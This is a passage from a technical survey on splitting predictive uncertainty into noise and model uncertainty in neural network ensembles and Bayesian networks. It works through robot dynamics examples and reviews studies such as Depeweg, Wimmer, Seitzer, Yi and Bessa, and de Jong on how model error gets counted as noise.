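Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the entropy split finds informative data when the noise is complicated. Their Bayesian neural network has an additional input z, a random number drawn afresh for each prediction. Because z passes through the whole network, it can produce noise of almost any shape, including outcomes that fall into two separate groups. The expected entropy given the weights then covers the randomness from z. (This assumes that training can tell the effect of z from that of the weights, which is a problem of its own.)

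In one task, the outcome was 7 sin(x) plus noise whose size varied with x. The 750 training inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with few in between. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where more data would help most, but total entropy did not identify them.

In a second task, the outcome followed either 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x), with equal probability, and data became scarcer as x increased. The expected entropy was roughly symmetric around x = 0.75, close to where the curves cross and the two groups of outcomes merge. Mutual information generally rose with x, as data became scarcer. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) also noticed a slight dip in mutual information between x = −0.5 and x = 0.75 in an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*. They suggest it arose partly because a function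 with two branches takes more data to learn than a function with one.

The third task was the wet-chicken simulation of a canoeist near a waterfall. In each task, the researchers let the network select additional data for 150 rounds, and they repeated every run five times. They compared three selection criteria: the mutual information of the Bayesian network, its total entropy, and the total entropy of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that here assumed simple normal noise. The scores are log-likelihoods on separate test data, so higher is better.

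| Task | Mutual information | Total entropy | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Two branches | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

The gain of 0.61 on wet-chicken is large. It means that the network trained on data chosen by mutual information gave the test outcomes about 1.8 times the probability density, on a geometric average. There was little to gain on the two-branch task because total entropy and mutual information both rose where data were scarce.

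These results are good evidence for subtracting the noise before choosing data. They don't show that mutual information is better than disagreement, because no run chose data by the variance of the means. The quality of the split also depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. The setting they used gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method they treat as the gold standard, but two other settings did not.

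### Objections from classification

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the entropy split but dispute what its terms measure. They consider a learner that predicts one of a fixed set of classes and list properties that a measure of each type of uncertainty should have.

One of their examples is a coin of unknown bias. If the learner considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. If the learner knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the epistemic part rises to the full 1 bit. Yet this learner knows more, since it has ruled out every bias in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures how far the candidate models diverge from their average rather than how ignorant the learner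 is.

It is reasonable for mutual information to be highest in the second case, because one toss would reveal which coin it is, whereas one toss reveals little about a completely unknown bias. The objection is therefore strongest against using mutual information as a measure of total ignorance, and much weaker against using it to decide what to observe next. Even *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Wimmer, calls the requirement of maximum epistemic uncertainty for a uniform distribution controversial.

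Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the epistemic and aleatoric parts to get total uncertainty. Before seeing any data, a learner should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both measures have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the true process is noisy. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise, and that this bound would rise toward the correct value as data accumulate.

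In experiments on image classification, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. The noise in the images had not changed, so the estimate must have included some epistemic uncertainty.

### Which objections apply to continuous states

The argument against adding the aleatoric and epistemic terms assumes that both have the same maximum. This holds in classification, where neither entropy nor mutual information can exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. Entropy over continuous states has no maximum, so the argument as stated fails there. An ensemble of M networks does limit the epistemic term to ln M, but not the aleatoric term. A more serious concern is that the aleatoric estimate depends on how much the networks have learned, which applies to robot dynamics models as much as to image classifiers.

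For continuous states, the objection about ignorance applies mainly where the noise is large compared with the range of plausible averages. Suppose a learner believes that the average slide on some patch is either 0 or 10 cm, with equal probability, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The mutual information is 0.69 nats. For a more ignorant learner, who considers every average between 0 and 10 cm equally plausible, it is higher, at about 1.06 nats, because a continuous outcome can distinguish between many candidates at once. This is the order Wimmer and colleagues would want. With noise of 10 cm, the order reverses, with about 0.11 nats for the first learner and 0.04 for the more ignorant one.

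Greater ignorance is still not guaranteed to get a higher score. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range, so Bülte and colleagues instead require epistemic uncertainty to be highest when the plausible parameters have infinite variance. Their entropy-based measure doesn't meet this requirement, because it gave 0.37 for one distribution with infinite variance and 0.52 for another with finite variance.

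Wimmer and colleagues also require that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when all the candidate models shift together. Mutual information fails this requirement for coin flips, because it is larger for a given range of plausible biases when that range lies further from one half. For normal predictions, mutual information stays the same when all the means shift but changes when all the variances do. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) moved a range of plausible noise variances from 1–2 up to 2–3 with everything else unchanged. The entropy-based epistemic measures fell, while the variance of the means stayed the same.

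The mutual information of the five networks also falls when their noise variance rises from 0.04 to 1. This is correct for a planner used to choose informative observations, because more noise makes the next observation less informative. But a safety check that treats the lower value as better knowledge would be wrong, because the noise doesn't make the predicted average any more accurate.

Entropy can be negative only for continuous states. Bülte and colleagues consider this a major drawback, because a negative amount of uncertainty has no natural interpretation and no fixed correction can remove it. As the predicted variance approaches zero, the entropy falls without limit. A planner that penalizes aleatoric entropy could therefore gain an arbitrarily large bonus for steering into states where the networks predict almost no noise, even if that prediction is wrong. Penalizing the variance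 instead avoids this, because variance can't fall below zero.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to measure. They propose starting from the decision the prediction is meant to inform. Someone specifies a loss for each combination of action and outcome, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities for the outcomes. They use that lowest expected loss as the measure of uncertainty.

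If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is −ln of the probability given to the outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy. The task therefore determines which of the two splits to use. Fishkov and colleagues derive both splits in a similar way and add measures for other losses. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) construct a family of measures for several outputs at once, and the user can choose how sensitive the measures are to rare, extreme outcomes.

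Neither standard split represents the loss for a robot near a drop, where falling is far worse than stopping short and how far the robot goes over the edge makes little difference. For the five networks that differ only in the noise they predict, disagreement is zero and mutual information is 0.10 nats, but an engineer can't tell from either number how likely a fall is.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the amount by which uncertainty should fall as more data arrive. That amount depends on which data the learner will collect and how it will learn from them. Mutual information only estimates this reduction, using outcomes that the model simulates, and these can be badly wrong when data are few.

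They tested the estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation. In the continuous case, the data came from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the model had to learn from between 1 and 1,000 samples. Mutual information was a fairly poor estimate of how much the predictive entropy would eventually fall with unlimited data, but a better estimate of how much one real observation would shrink the uncertainty about the parameters. They don't claim that this holds in general, but it would explain why mutual information works well for choosing the next data point, where the effect of a single observation matters. An engineer deciding whether another year of data collection is worthwhile needs to know how far predictive entropy would fall in the long run.

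In these experiments, the error in the long-run estimate comes entirely from the aleatoric term. If the model overstates the entropy of the noise, mutual information understates the eventual reduction in entropy by the same amount. Suppose that the true noise variance in the five-network example is 0.04 but every network predicts 0.08. With unlimited data, the entropy of the prediction would fall by 0.46 nats, but the mutual information is only 0.11, although disagreement is still 0.02. An explorer guided by mutual information would then tend to avoid places where its networks' errors inflate their noise estimates.

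## How model error ends up counted as noise

Networks overstate noise because they estimate it from how far the recorded states fall from the predicted mean, and that distance includes any error in the mean. The training data contains no other evidence of how much the next state varies.

### What a variance output learns

Take one state variable at a given state and action. Write f for the true average outcome, f̂ for the mean that a network predicts, and σ² for the noise variance. A new outcome is y = f + ε, where ε is the noise, so

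y − f̂ = (f − f̂) + ε

Square both sides and average over the noise. The cross term, 2(f − f̂)ε, averages to zero because ε has mean zero and a new draw doesn't depend on the prediction. The average squared error is therefore

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̂)²

The Gaussian likelihood loss, (y − f̂)²/v + log v, is smallest on average when the predicted variance v equals the average of (y − f̂)². The network therefore learns v = σ² + (f − f̂)², the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean.

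Yi and Bessa (2026, *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*) prove that when a network is trained on limited data, the variance it learns includes model error as well as noise. The same point is central to the argument of *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025). That paper's main text gives the learned variance as E[(y − f̂)²] + σ², which counts the noise twice because the average squared error already includes it. The appendix has the correct form.

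Suppose narrow strips of polished and rough ice alternate across part of the robot's yard. The networks in the robot's ensemble take its position as an input, so they could learn the pattern, but each has fitted one smooth curve through the strips. The true average slide is 0.3 m longer than predicted on the polished strips and 0.3 m shorter on the rough ones. The noise variance is 0.01, but the networks learn a variance of 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, ten times the true value. They all make the same error, known as a bias, so their disagreement stays near zero. The standard split therefore counts nearly all the uncertainty here as noise, although 0.09 of the learned variance is model error that the networks could remove by learning the pattern.

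The total variance is still about right, since squared errors on the patch average 0.10. A planner that only needs to know the likely size of prediction errors is therefore little affected. But an agent that explores where disagreement is high has no reason to visit the patch, and one that also penalizes aleatoric uncertainty will avoid it.

Errors that the networks don't share can enter the aleatoric estimate too. Suppose that each network's variance output matches its own squared errors on new data, so that vᵢ = σ² + (f − f̂ᵢ)². If f̄ is the average of the M predicted means, the average of the variance outputs is

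(1/M) ∑ vᵢ = σ² + (f − f̄)² + (1/M) ∑ (f̂ᵢ − f̄)²

The last term is the disagreement, which the law of total variance adds a second time. In the earlier example, five networks predicted means from 0.8 to 1.2 m, with a disagreement of 0.02. If the true average is 1.0 m and the noise variance is 0.04, the aleatoric estimate would be 0.06 and the total 0.08, even with no bias.

### Bias in a trained ensemble

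Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on a known function, y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)), plus noise with standard deviation x². The curve swings up and down quickly with little noise for x below 0.4, and is smooth with large noise for larger x. A correct split would therefore give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

On the left, the networks failed to fit the curve and predicted far too much noise, while their predictions differed little from one another. The problem persisted there as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points. The networks were flexible enough to represent the curve, and Jiménez and colleagues attribute the misfit to regularization, measures such as early stopping that keep a network from fitting every detail of its data.

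With 100 training points, the ensemble's bias averaged 0.147 and its disagreement 0.007. Disagreement is a variance, so it should be compared with the squared bias, which was at least 0.022, or three times the disagreement. With 500 points, the squared bias was at least 0.010 and the disagreement 0.004.

They also measured how much of the remaining epistemic uncertainty an ensemble captures. They drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each, so that they could measure both the data part and the training part that Sluijterman and colleagues distinguish. With 100 points per data set, the variance across all these networks averaged 0.041. The ordinary ensemble captured 0.007 of that 0.041, and an ensemble whose members each trained on a random 60% of the data captured 0.006.

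Jiménez and colleagues conclude that ordinary ensembles capture only the variation due to training. That limitation can't fully explain the gap, because variation due to training was the larger part at almost every input they compared. An ensemble that captured all the variation due to training should have shown at least about half of 0.041.

Their explanation works better for a set of 1.2 million New York taxi trips, which they divided into 100 parts, training five networks on each. The predicted trip duration, on a logarithmic scale, had a variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training. An ordinary ensemble had a variance of 0.0083. Bias also mattered less on average. The ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a mean noise estimate only 0.0004 away from that of networks trained on all of them, though the difference was larger where predictions were worse. The true noise is unknown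 for these trips, so this comparison would not show any bias that remained in the networks trained on the full set.

They advise checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds suits ensembles but not every method. With 100 points on the synthetic curve, the Laplace approximation, a common way to approximate a Bayesian neural network, gave an epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the reference value.

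Repeating the same stride from the same spot would reveal the bias in the ice example, since noise varies between repeats and bias doesn't. The repeats would have a variance of 0.01, and their average would be 0.3 m from the prediction. The average squared error on held-out data would not reveal the bias, because it would again be 0.10.

### How overfitting hides the noise

The derivation assumes a new outcome, but networks train on outcomes that have already influenced their predicted means. Suppose a robot repeats one action n times and a network predicts the average of the recorded outcomes. Those outcomes lie closer to their own average than new ones would. Their expected squared distance from it is

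σ² (1 − 1/n)

A variance fitted to these distances would on average be three-quarters of the true noise variance with four attempts, and zero with one attempt.

A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so almost every transition is a single attempt. A large network can pass through all the recorded outcomes, noise included. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted variance is

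(v − (y − f̂)²) / v²

As the error y − f̂ approaches zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to v approaches 1/v, which is always positive, so training keeps lowering v, and the gradient grows as v shrinks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of three core problems in training networks to predict their own variance.

Yi and Bessa prove that for a single data point, the loss has no minimum at any finite mean and log-variance. The loss falls without limit as the mean moves toward the recorded outcome and the variance toward zero. The proof doesn't extend to different outcomes from inputs that the network cannot tell apart. If the same state and action led to 1.0 m once and 1.2 m another time, the loss is smallest at a mean of 1.1 m and a variance of 0.01 m². The collapse in variance therefore affects networks flexible enough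 to memorize individual transitions.

The same network can predict almost no noise on strides it has memorized and too much on ice it can't fit. Jordahn and colleagues found that jointly trained networks often predicted variances close to zero but still ranked inputs correctly from less to more noisy. Multiplying the variances by a constant fitted to held-out data could restore the right scale, but it would not separate bias from noise, because both contribute to the errors on that data.

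### Why badly fitted regions get less weight

The Gaussian likelihood can also help a bias persist. During training, each transition pulls on the predicted mean in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to that mean:

−2(y − f̂) / v

If a typical error on firm ground is 0.01 m and the learned variance is 0.0001, a stride there produces a loss gradient of magnitude 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200 with respect to the predicted mean. On the strips of ice, where the error is 0.3 m and the learned variance is 0.10, the magnitude is 2 × 0.3 / 0.10 = 6. The gradient is more than thirty times smaller on ice even though the error is thirty times larger. With squared error alone as the loss, the magnitudes would be 0.02 on firm ground and 0.6 on ice.

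Giving less weight to high-variance data makes sense if the variance is real noise, because a noisy outcome gives less information about the average. But if the variance comes mostly from a poor fit, the lower weight slows the training that would improve the fit.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem on a sine wave with amplitude 0.4 and noise standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood still missed part of the wave after 10 million updates, while training with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000. The likelihood-trained network first learned roughly a straight line, with a large variance to cover the errors, and then began to fit the wave from one end. As the variance shrank there, the rest of the wave had less influence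 on training. By the end, the weighting was equivalent to sampling a point from the badly fitted region with probability about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³.

A similar pattern appeared in a dynamics model of a sliding object. The network predicted high variance for a fraction of the transitions and learned little from them. Those transitions were the most important to predict correctly because they contained physical interactions.

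Jordahn and colleagues did not run into this problem. In their experiments on molecules, images and tables of data, networks trained with the Gaussian likelihood usually predicted the mean about as well as networks trained without a variance output. They suggest that others may have stopped training too early because they monitored the likelihood on validation data instead of the error of the mean. Stopping early can't explain the result on the sine wave, where Seitzer and colleagues trained the network for 10 million updates. The severity of the problem probably depends on how much the learned variances differ between regions. A simulated robot that moves almost deterministically until it touches something is closer to the sine wave than to the datasets Jordahn and colleagues used, so the problem is more of a concern for dynamics models than their results suggest.

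### Repairs to the training

A repair could reduce the bias or identify the remaining bias as epistemic uncertainty. None of the three repairs below, from 2022 and 2026, does the second.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which later papers use as a standard baseline. It multiplies each transition's loss by v^β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. This changes the weight of a transition's error in training the mean from 1/v to 1/v^(1−β). In the yard, where the learned variances are 0.0001 and 0.10, an error on firm ground counts a thousand times as much as an equal error on ice without this factor. With β = 0.5, it counts about 32 times as much, and with β = 1, the two count equally.

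The table shows results from testing β-NLL on two dynamics tasks, predicting how an object moves in a one-dimensional simulation and in a simulation of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. It gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the log-likelihood, where higher is better. The last row uses Student's t-distribution, which allows for more frequent large errors than a normal distribution.

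| Training loss | Sliding: error | Sliding: log-likelihood | Robot arm: error | Robot arm: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Student's t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |

With β = 0.5, the error was two-thirds lower on the sliding task and about 40% lower on the robot arm task than with the Gaussian likelihood. The t-distribution gave better likelihoods but less accurate means. Seitzer and colleagues accept that no single loss is best for every purpose, since the best choice depends on whether the badly predicted points are noise or merely difficult.

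β-NLL can therefore reduce bias, but it doesn't change how the network accounts for any bias that remains. For a fixed mean, the extra factor leaves the best variance at σ² + (f − f̂)², as Jiménez and colleagues also point out. If β-NLL halved the error on the strips of ice to 0.15 m, the learned variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.0325, still more than three times the true noise.

Yi and Bessa train the parts of the model separately. They first train a network to predict only the mean, using squared error. With this mean fixed, a second network learns the variance from the squared errors on the training data. Squared normal errors follow a gamma distribution, so this network uses a gamma likelihood, which avoids the high powers of v in the denominator of the gradient. Finally, a Bayesian neural network takes the learned variance as given, and its posterior gives an updated mean and the epistemic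 uncertainty. The results settled after the last two steps were repeated once.

Their main test used simulations of materials deforming under load. They simulated each test input 100 times, so the true mean and noise were known. They scored the noise estimate by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true normal distributions, where lower is better. With 50 training sequences, the distance was 0.021 with the gamma likelihood and 0.043 when β-NLL replaced it in the variance step. With 1,000 sequences, the distances were 0.0067 and 0.0104.

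This distance is the square root of the sum of two squared errors, one in the mean and one in the noise's standard deviation, so a more accurate mean reduces it even if the noise estimate is no better. The gamma version had a more accurate mean, with an error of 15% against 25% at 50 sequences. Its overall prediction was better, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the noise estimate.

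Stronger evidence comes from face photographs for which several people guessed each subject's age. The Wasserstein distance was 13.5 for the full method, 18.6 for β-NLL and 20.4 for a Bayesian network trained on mean and variance together. The full method's error in the predicted mean was only 3% lower than β-NLL's, so much of the improvement probably came from the noise estimate. But intervals meant to cover 95% of cases covered only 55%.

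Separate training can also improve the epistemic estimate, because an inflated noise variance inflates that estimate too in a Bayesian network, as the σ²/n rule implies. Yi and Bessa observed this inflation in jointly trained networks on the materials data. With 50 sequences, the calibration error of the epistemic uncertainty, which compares stated confidence with actual coverage, was 0.135 for their method and 0.176 for joint training. With 1,000 sequences, the two were nearly equal (0.020 and 0.022, respectively).

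Yi and Bessa state that their variance estimate includes the squared bias. They expect less bias because the mean is easier to train by itself, which they observed in their experiments but did not prove in general. Their variance network also learns from the same data as the mean, so if the mean overfits, the noise estimate would still be too small. On images that differed from the training data, both uncertainties rose, although only the epistemic one should have. Experiments designed to separate the two estimates test for the same kind of mixing.

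To address overfitting, Jordahn and colleagues train a network to predict the mean, freeze it, and fit the variance on held-out data. They predict the variance using linear functions of each layer's activations, then combine the predictions. The earlier layers matter because the last layer of a network trained only to predict the mean may not retain information about the noise.

The method achieved a better likelihood on nine of ten molecular properties than a constant variance or any of four ways of training the mean and variance jointly. For one measure of molecular energy, its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −3.46, against −2.98 for the best alternative. On California house prices, β-NLL did better, with 0.43 against the method's 0.52. The method also works on models that take too much computation to retrain. On two networks trained on 100 million molecules, replacing a constant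 variance with the method lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.29 to −1.36 and from −0.35 to −1.94.

Fitting the variance on held-out data after training does not reduce bias, because the mean stays frozen. The held-out outcomes are new to the network, which closely matches the conditions of the derivation, so the fitted variance includes all of the squared error. Consider a model that memorizes every stride and predicts the outcome of the nearest one. If the true average hardly changes between neighbouring strides, its error on a new stride is the difference between two independent draws of noise, each with variance σ². A variance fitted to its training errors would be zero, while one fitted to its held-out errors would be about 2σ². The held-out value correctly describes the model's accuracy, but half of it is epistemic. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that a variance output treats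 the total error as aleatoric, and their tests measure the quality of the overall prediction, not how well it separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

### When noise inputs and weights are interchangeable

Another fault affects Bayesian networks with a random input z, like those that Depeweg and colleagues used for active learning. Training must infer both the weights W and a separate value of z for every recorded transition. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) show in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* that many combinations of weights and noise values explain the same data equally well.

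Their simplest example is a network with one unit, which applies a fixed function to W(x + z), where x is the known input. Choose any nonzero number C, and replace W and z with

Ŵ = W/C and ẑ = (C − 1)x + Cz

Then Ŵ(x + ẑ) = (W/C)(Cx + Cz) = W(x + z), so the output for each recorded transition is unchanged. But the new noise values ẑ depend on x, which violates the assumption that noise is independent of the input.

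Suppose that W = 1 and C = ½, so that Ŵ = 2 and ẑ = −x/2 + z/2. For a new input, the network can't infer ẑ from the outcome, so it draws z from the assumed noise distribution and computes 2(x + z) instead of the true system's x + z. Before the unit applies its function, the input has twice its true effect and the noise has four times its true variance.

More data won't necessarily rule out the wrong solution, because Bayesian training gives higher scores to noise values closer to zero. If z has a variance of 1 and x² averages 2, the average of ẑ² is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 0.75, compared with 1 for the true noise values. The wrong solution gains this advantage on every transition, while the prior on the weight counts only once. Yacoby and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, the probability that some wrong solution scores higher than the truth approaches 1 as the data grow. Their proof concerns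 the single most probable combination of weights and noise values.

The problem also arose with variational inference, a common way to approximate the whole posterior. Yacoby and colleagues tried several starting points on five random data sets from Depeweg and colleagues' two-branch task. On four of the data sets, the solution with the best training score fitted the data worse than the true function did and gave probability to outcomes where there were no data. This may help explain why Depeweg and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty well with only one of their three approximation settings.

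As a remedy, Yacoby and colleagues start training from the weights of an ordinary network, with the noise values centred on zero. They then restrict training to solutions in which the noise is independent of the input and follows its assumed distribution. This method improved predictions and uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. Ordinary probabilistic ensembles have no noise input, so they avoid this fault.

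### Disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement can also shrink when an engineer makes the networks larger without adding data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case where this must happen, an ensemble whose members are each the average of K independently trained networks. If the individual predictions have variance τ² across training runs, the averages have variance τ²/K. A variance of 0.02 between single networks becomes 0.00125 between averages of 16. Kirsch saw this pattern in a regression problem with four training points, using ten groups of up to 64 networks.

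Kirsch then reproduced an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, training ensembles of ten networks to recognize handwritten digits and varying the network width between ensembles. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrow ones, but the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network fell as width increased. It fell even for pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen in training.

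Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble, averaging over many parts that would disagree with each other. In support, Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing mutual information. But Kirsch deliberately selected subnetworks that differed, and accepts that other explanations are possible. Theory about infinitely wide networks may also be relevant, though Kirsch calls the connection speculative. In the linear model that Young solved exactly, disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, so the effect of width may depend on that scale too.

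Part of the fall in ensemble disagreement may be correct, because training contributes less uncertainty if wider networks really do vary less between runs. But the uncertainty due to the random data sample and any bias the networks share don't necessarily shrink with it. An ensemble trained on one data set may therefore show almost no disagreement while both remain.

Inputs can keep their ranking even when the scale of their scores changes. Mutual information distinguished clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, although the average gap between their scores narrowed. In a separate test with 24 image classifiers, grouping the networks into larger sub-ensembles made unfamiliar images somewhat harder to detect. Kirsch's experiments don't include dynamics models, which are often much smaller than image classifiers. Still, a safety filter's fixed disagreement threshold may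 correspond to a different level of error after an engineer replaces the dynamics ensemble with a wider one.

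## Experiments that test whether the two estimates are separate

Bias, overfitting and network size can all distort the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but it is hard to show that this has happened in a particular ensemble. Each recorded stride has only one outcome, so experimenters can't tell from it how much of the prediction error came from noise and how much from a wrong mean. They therefore change one uncertainty, by adding noise or removing training data, and measure both estimates. If the estimate of the other uncertainty also changes, the two may be entangled. Some experimenters generate the data themselves so that they know the true mean and noise level.

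### Early results

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on an artificial curve,

y = x sin(x) + ε₁x + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random draws from the same normal distribution. The standard deviation of the noise is about ten times larger at x = 10 than at x = 0. The networks trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10, and the test continued to x = 15, where the noise is half as large again. The comparison covered an ensemble of five networks, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) and Flipout (which learns a normal distribution for each weight).

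Beyond x = 10, the noise estimates of the ensemble and Flipout stayed flat while the true noise kept growing. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that aleatoric estimates are unreliable outside the training data. The training data contained no evidence about the noise beyond x = 10, and the variance of the means leaves out uncertainty about the noise, so neither estimate reflected the growing noise.

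Within the training range, dropout and DropConnect overstated the epistemic uncertainty. Flipout gave an epistemic estimate of zero on selected photographs of facial expressions. Outside the training data, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was larger with the β-NLL loss than with the ordinary Gaussian likelihood. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori rated ensembles best overall, but judged the regression results from plots without scoring them.

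Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplementing 19 methods and testing 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The entropy split applies to the twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that no existing approach separates the two uncertainties in practice.

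They accepted that some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was inevitable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. To estimate how much, they compared the methods' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the images, and found correlations of at most 0.45. The true uncertainties could be much more strongly correlated than that, because for almost all the methods, even the best aleatoric estimates had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same human disagreement.

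### Why correlated estimates can be correct

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) objects to using correlation as a test, mainly because accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated. For example, if a robot avoids ice, the noisiest parts of the yard will also have the fewest recorded strides, so both kinds of uncertainty will be high in the same places.

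A low correlation between the two estimates does not prove that they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since two sets of random numbers would also have a low correlation. *HybridFlow* (2025) nevertheless treats correlations closer to zero as a sign of better separation on three regression data sets.

De Jong and colleagues propose two criteria in place of correlation. *Consistency* requires each estimate to follow the true uncertainty it is meant to measure. *Orthogonality* requires that neither estimate follow the other's true uncertainty when the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

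Consistency alone does not show that a method has separated the two uncertainties. A method could report their sum as both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate. If the true uncertainties are independent and have equal variance, each estimate would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the uncertainty it is meant to measure.

To prove that the two criteria together are sufficient, de Jong and colleagues write the aleatoric estimate as

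a = αA + βE + error

where A and E are the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. Consistency rules out α = 0. When A and E are uncorrelated, the covariance of a with E is β times the variance of E, so orthogonality requires β = 0. The proof assumes that the estimate depends linearly on both uncertainties and that the error is unrelated to them.

### Changing the data and the labels

De Jong and colleagues tested both criteria on classifiers that used dropout, DropConnect, Flipout or an ensemble of ten networks. The datasets were CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings of people imagining movements.

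They combined each method with two splits, the entropy split and Gaussian logits. The second has the network predict a mean and a variance for each raw class score, then applies the variance split to those scores.

Their first experiment varied the size of the training set from 1% to 100% of the available data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the training set grows, and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same. The second experiment kept the inputs fixed and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. As more labels are shuffled, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly constant.

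Since they could not observe the true uncertainties, de Jong and colleagues used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in. They combined the results into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

UDE = ¼ ( |r(a, A) − 1| + |r(e, E) − 1| + |r(a, E)| + |r(e, A)| )

Here r is a correlation, a and e are the two estimates, A is the loss of accuracy from shuffling labels, and E is the loss of accuracy from removing data. The first two terms measure failures of consistency and the last two measure leakage. A perfect split scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5 if that total tracked accuracy perfectly.

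The table gives averages over the four data sets. Leakage is the size of the correlation, so lower is better in every column.

| Split and method | UDE | Leakage into aleatoric estimate | Leakage into epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian logits, dropout | 0.729 | 0.869 | 0.976 |
| Gaussian logits, DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.449 | 0.987 |
| Gaussian logits, Flipout | 0.507 | 0.714 | 0.907 |
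| Gaussian logits, ensemble | 0.590 | 0.740 | 0.988 |
| Entropy, dropout | 0.460 | 0.850 | 0.586 |
| Entropy, DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.498 | 0.666 |
| Entropy, Flipout | 0.363 | 0.530 | 0.733 |
| Entropy, ensemble | 0.434 | 0.868 | 0.626 |

With Gaussian logits, every method did worse on average than the 0.5 that total uncertainty could score. The entropy split did better, mainly because its estimates were more consistent and noise affected the epistemic one less. Flipout had the lowest average error, despite its poor results in 2022. The 2022 experiment used Flipout in several layers and disabled the prior, whereas de Jong and colleagues kept a prior and used Flipout only near the output. It is therefore hard to predict from a method's name how well it will separate the uncertainties.

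With the entropy split, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew in 13 of the 16 combinations of method and data set. Absorbed bias would make the estimate fall, because a network with more data should make smaller errors. The rise is likely due to memorization, since the networks went through the smallest training sets a hundred times as often to keep the number of updates constant, and this repetition could have made them overconfident.

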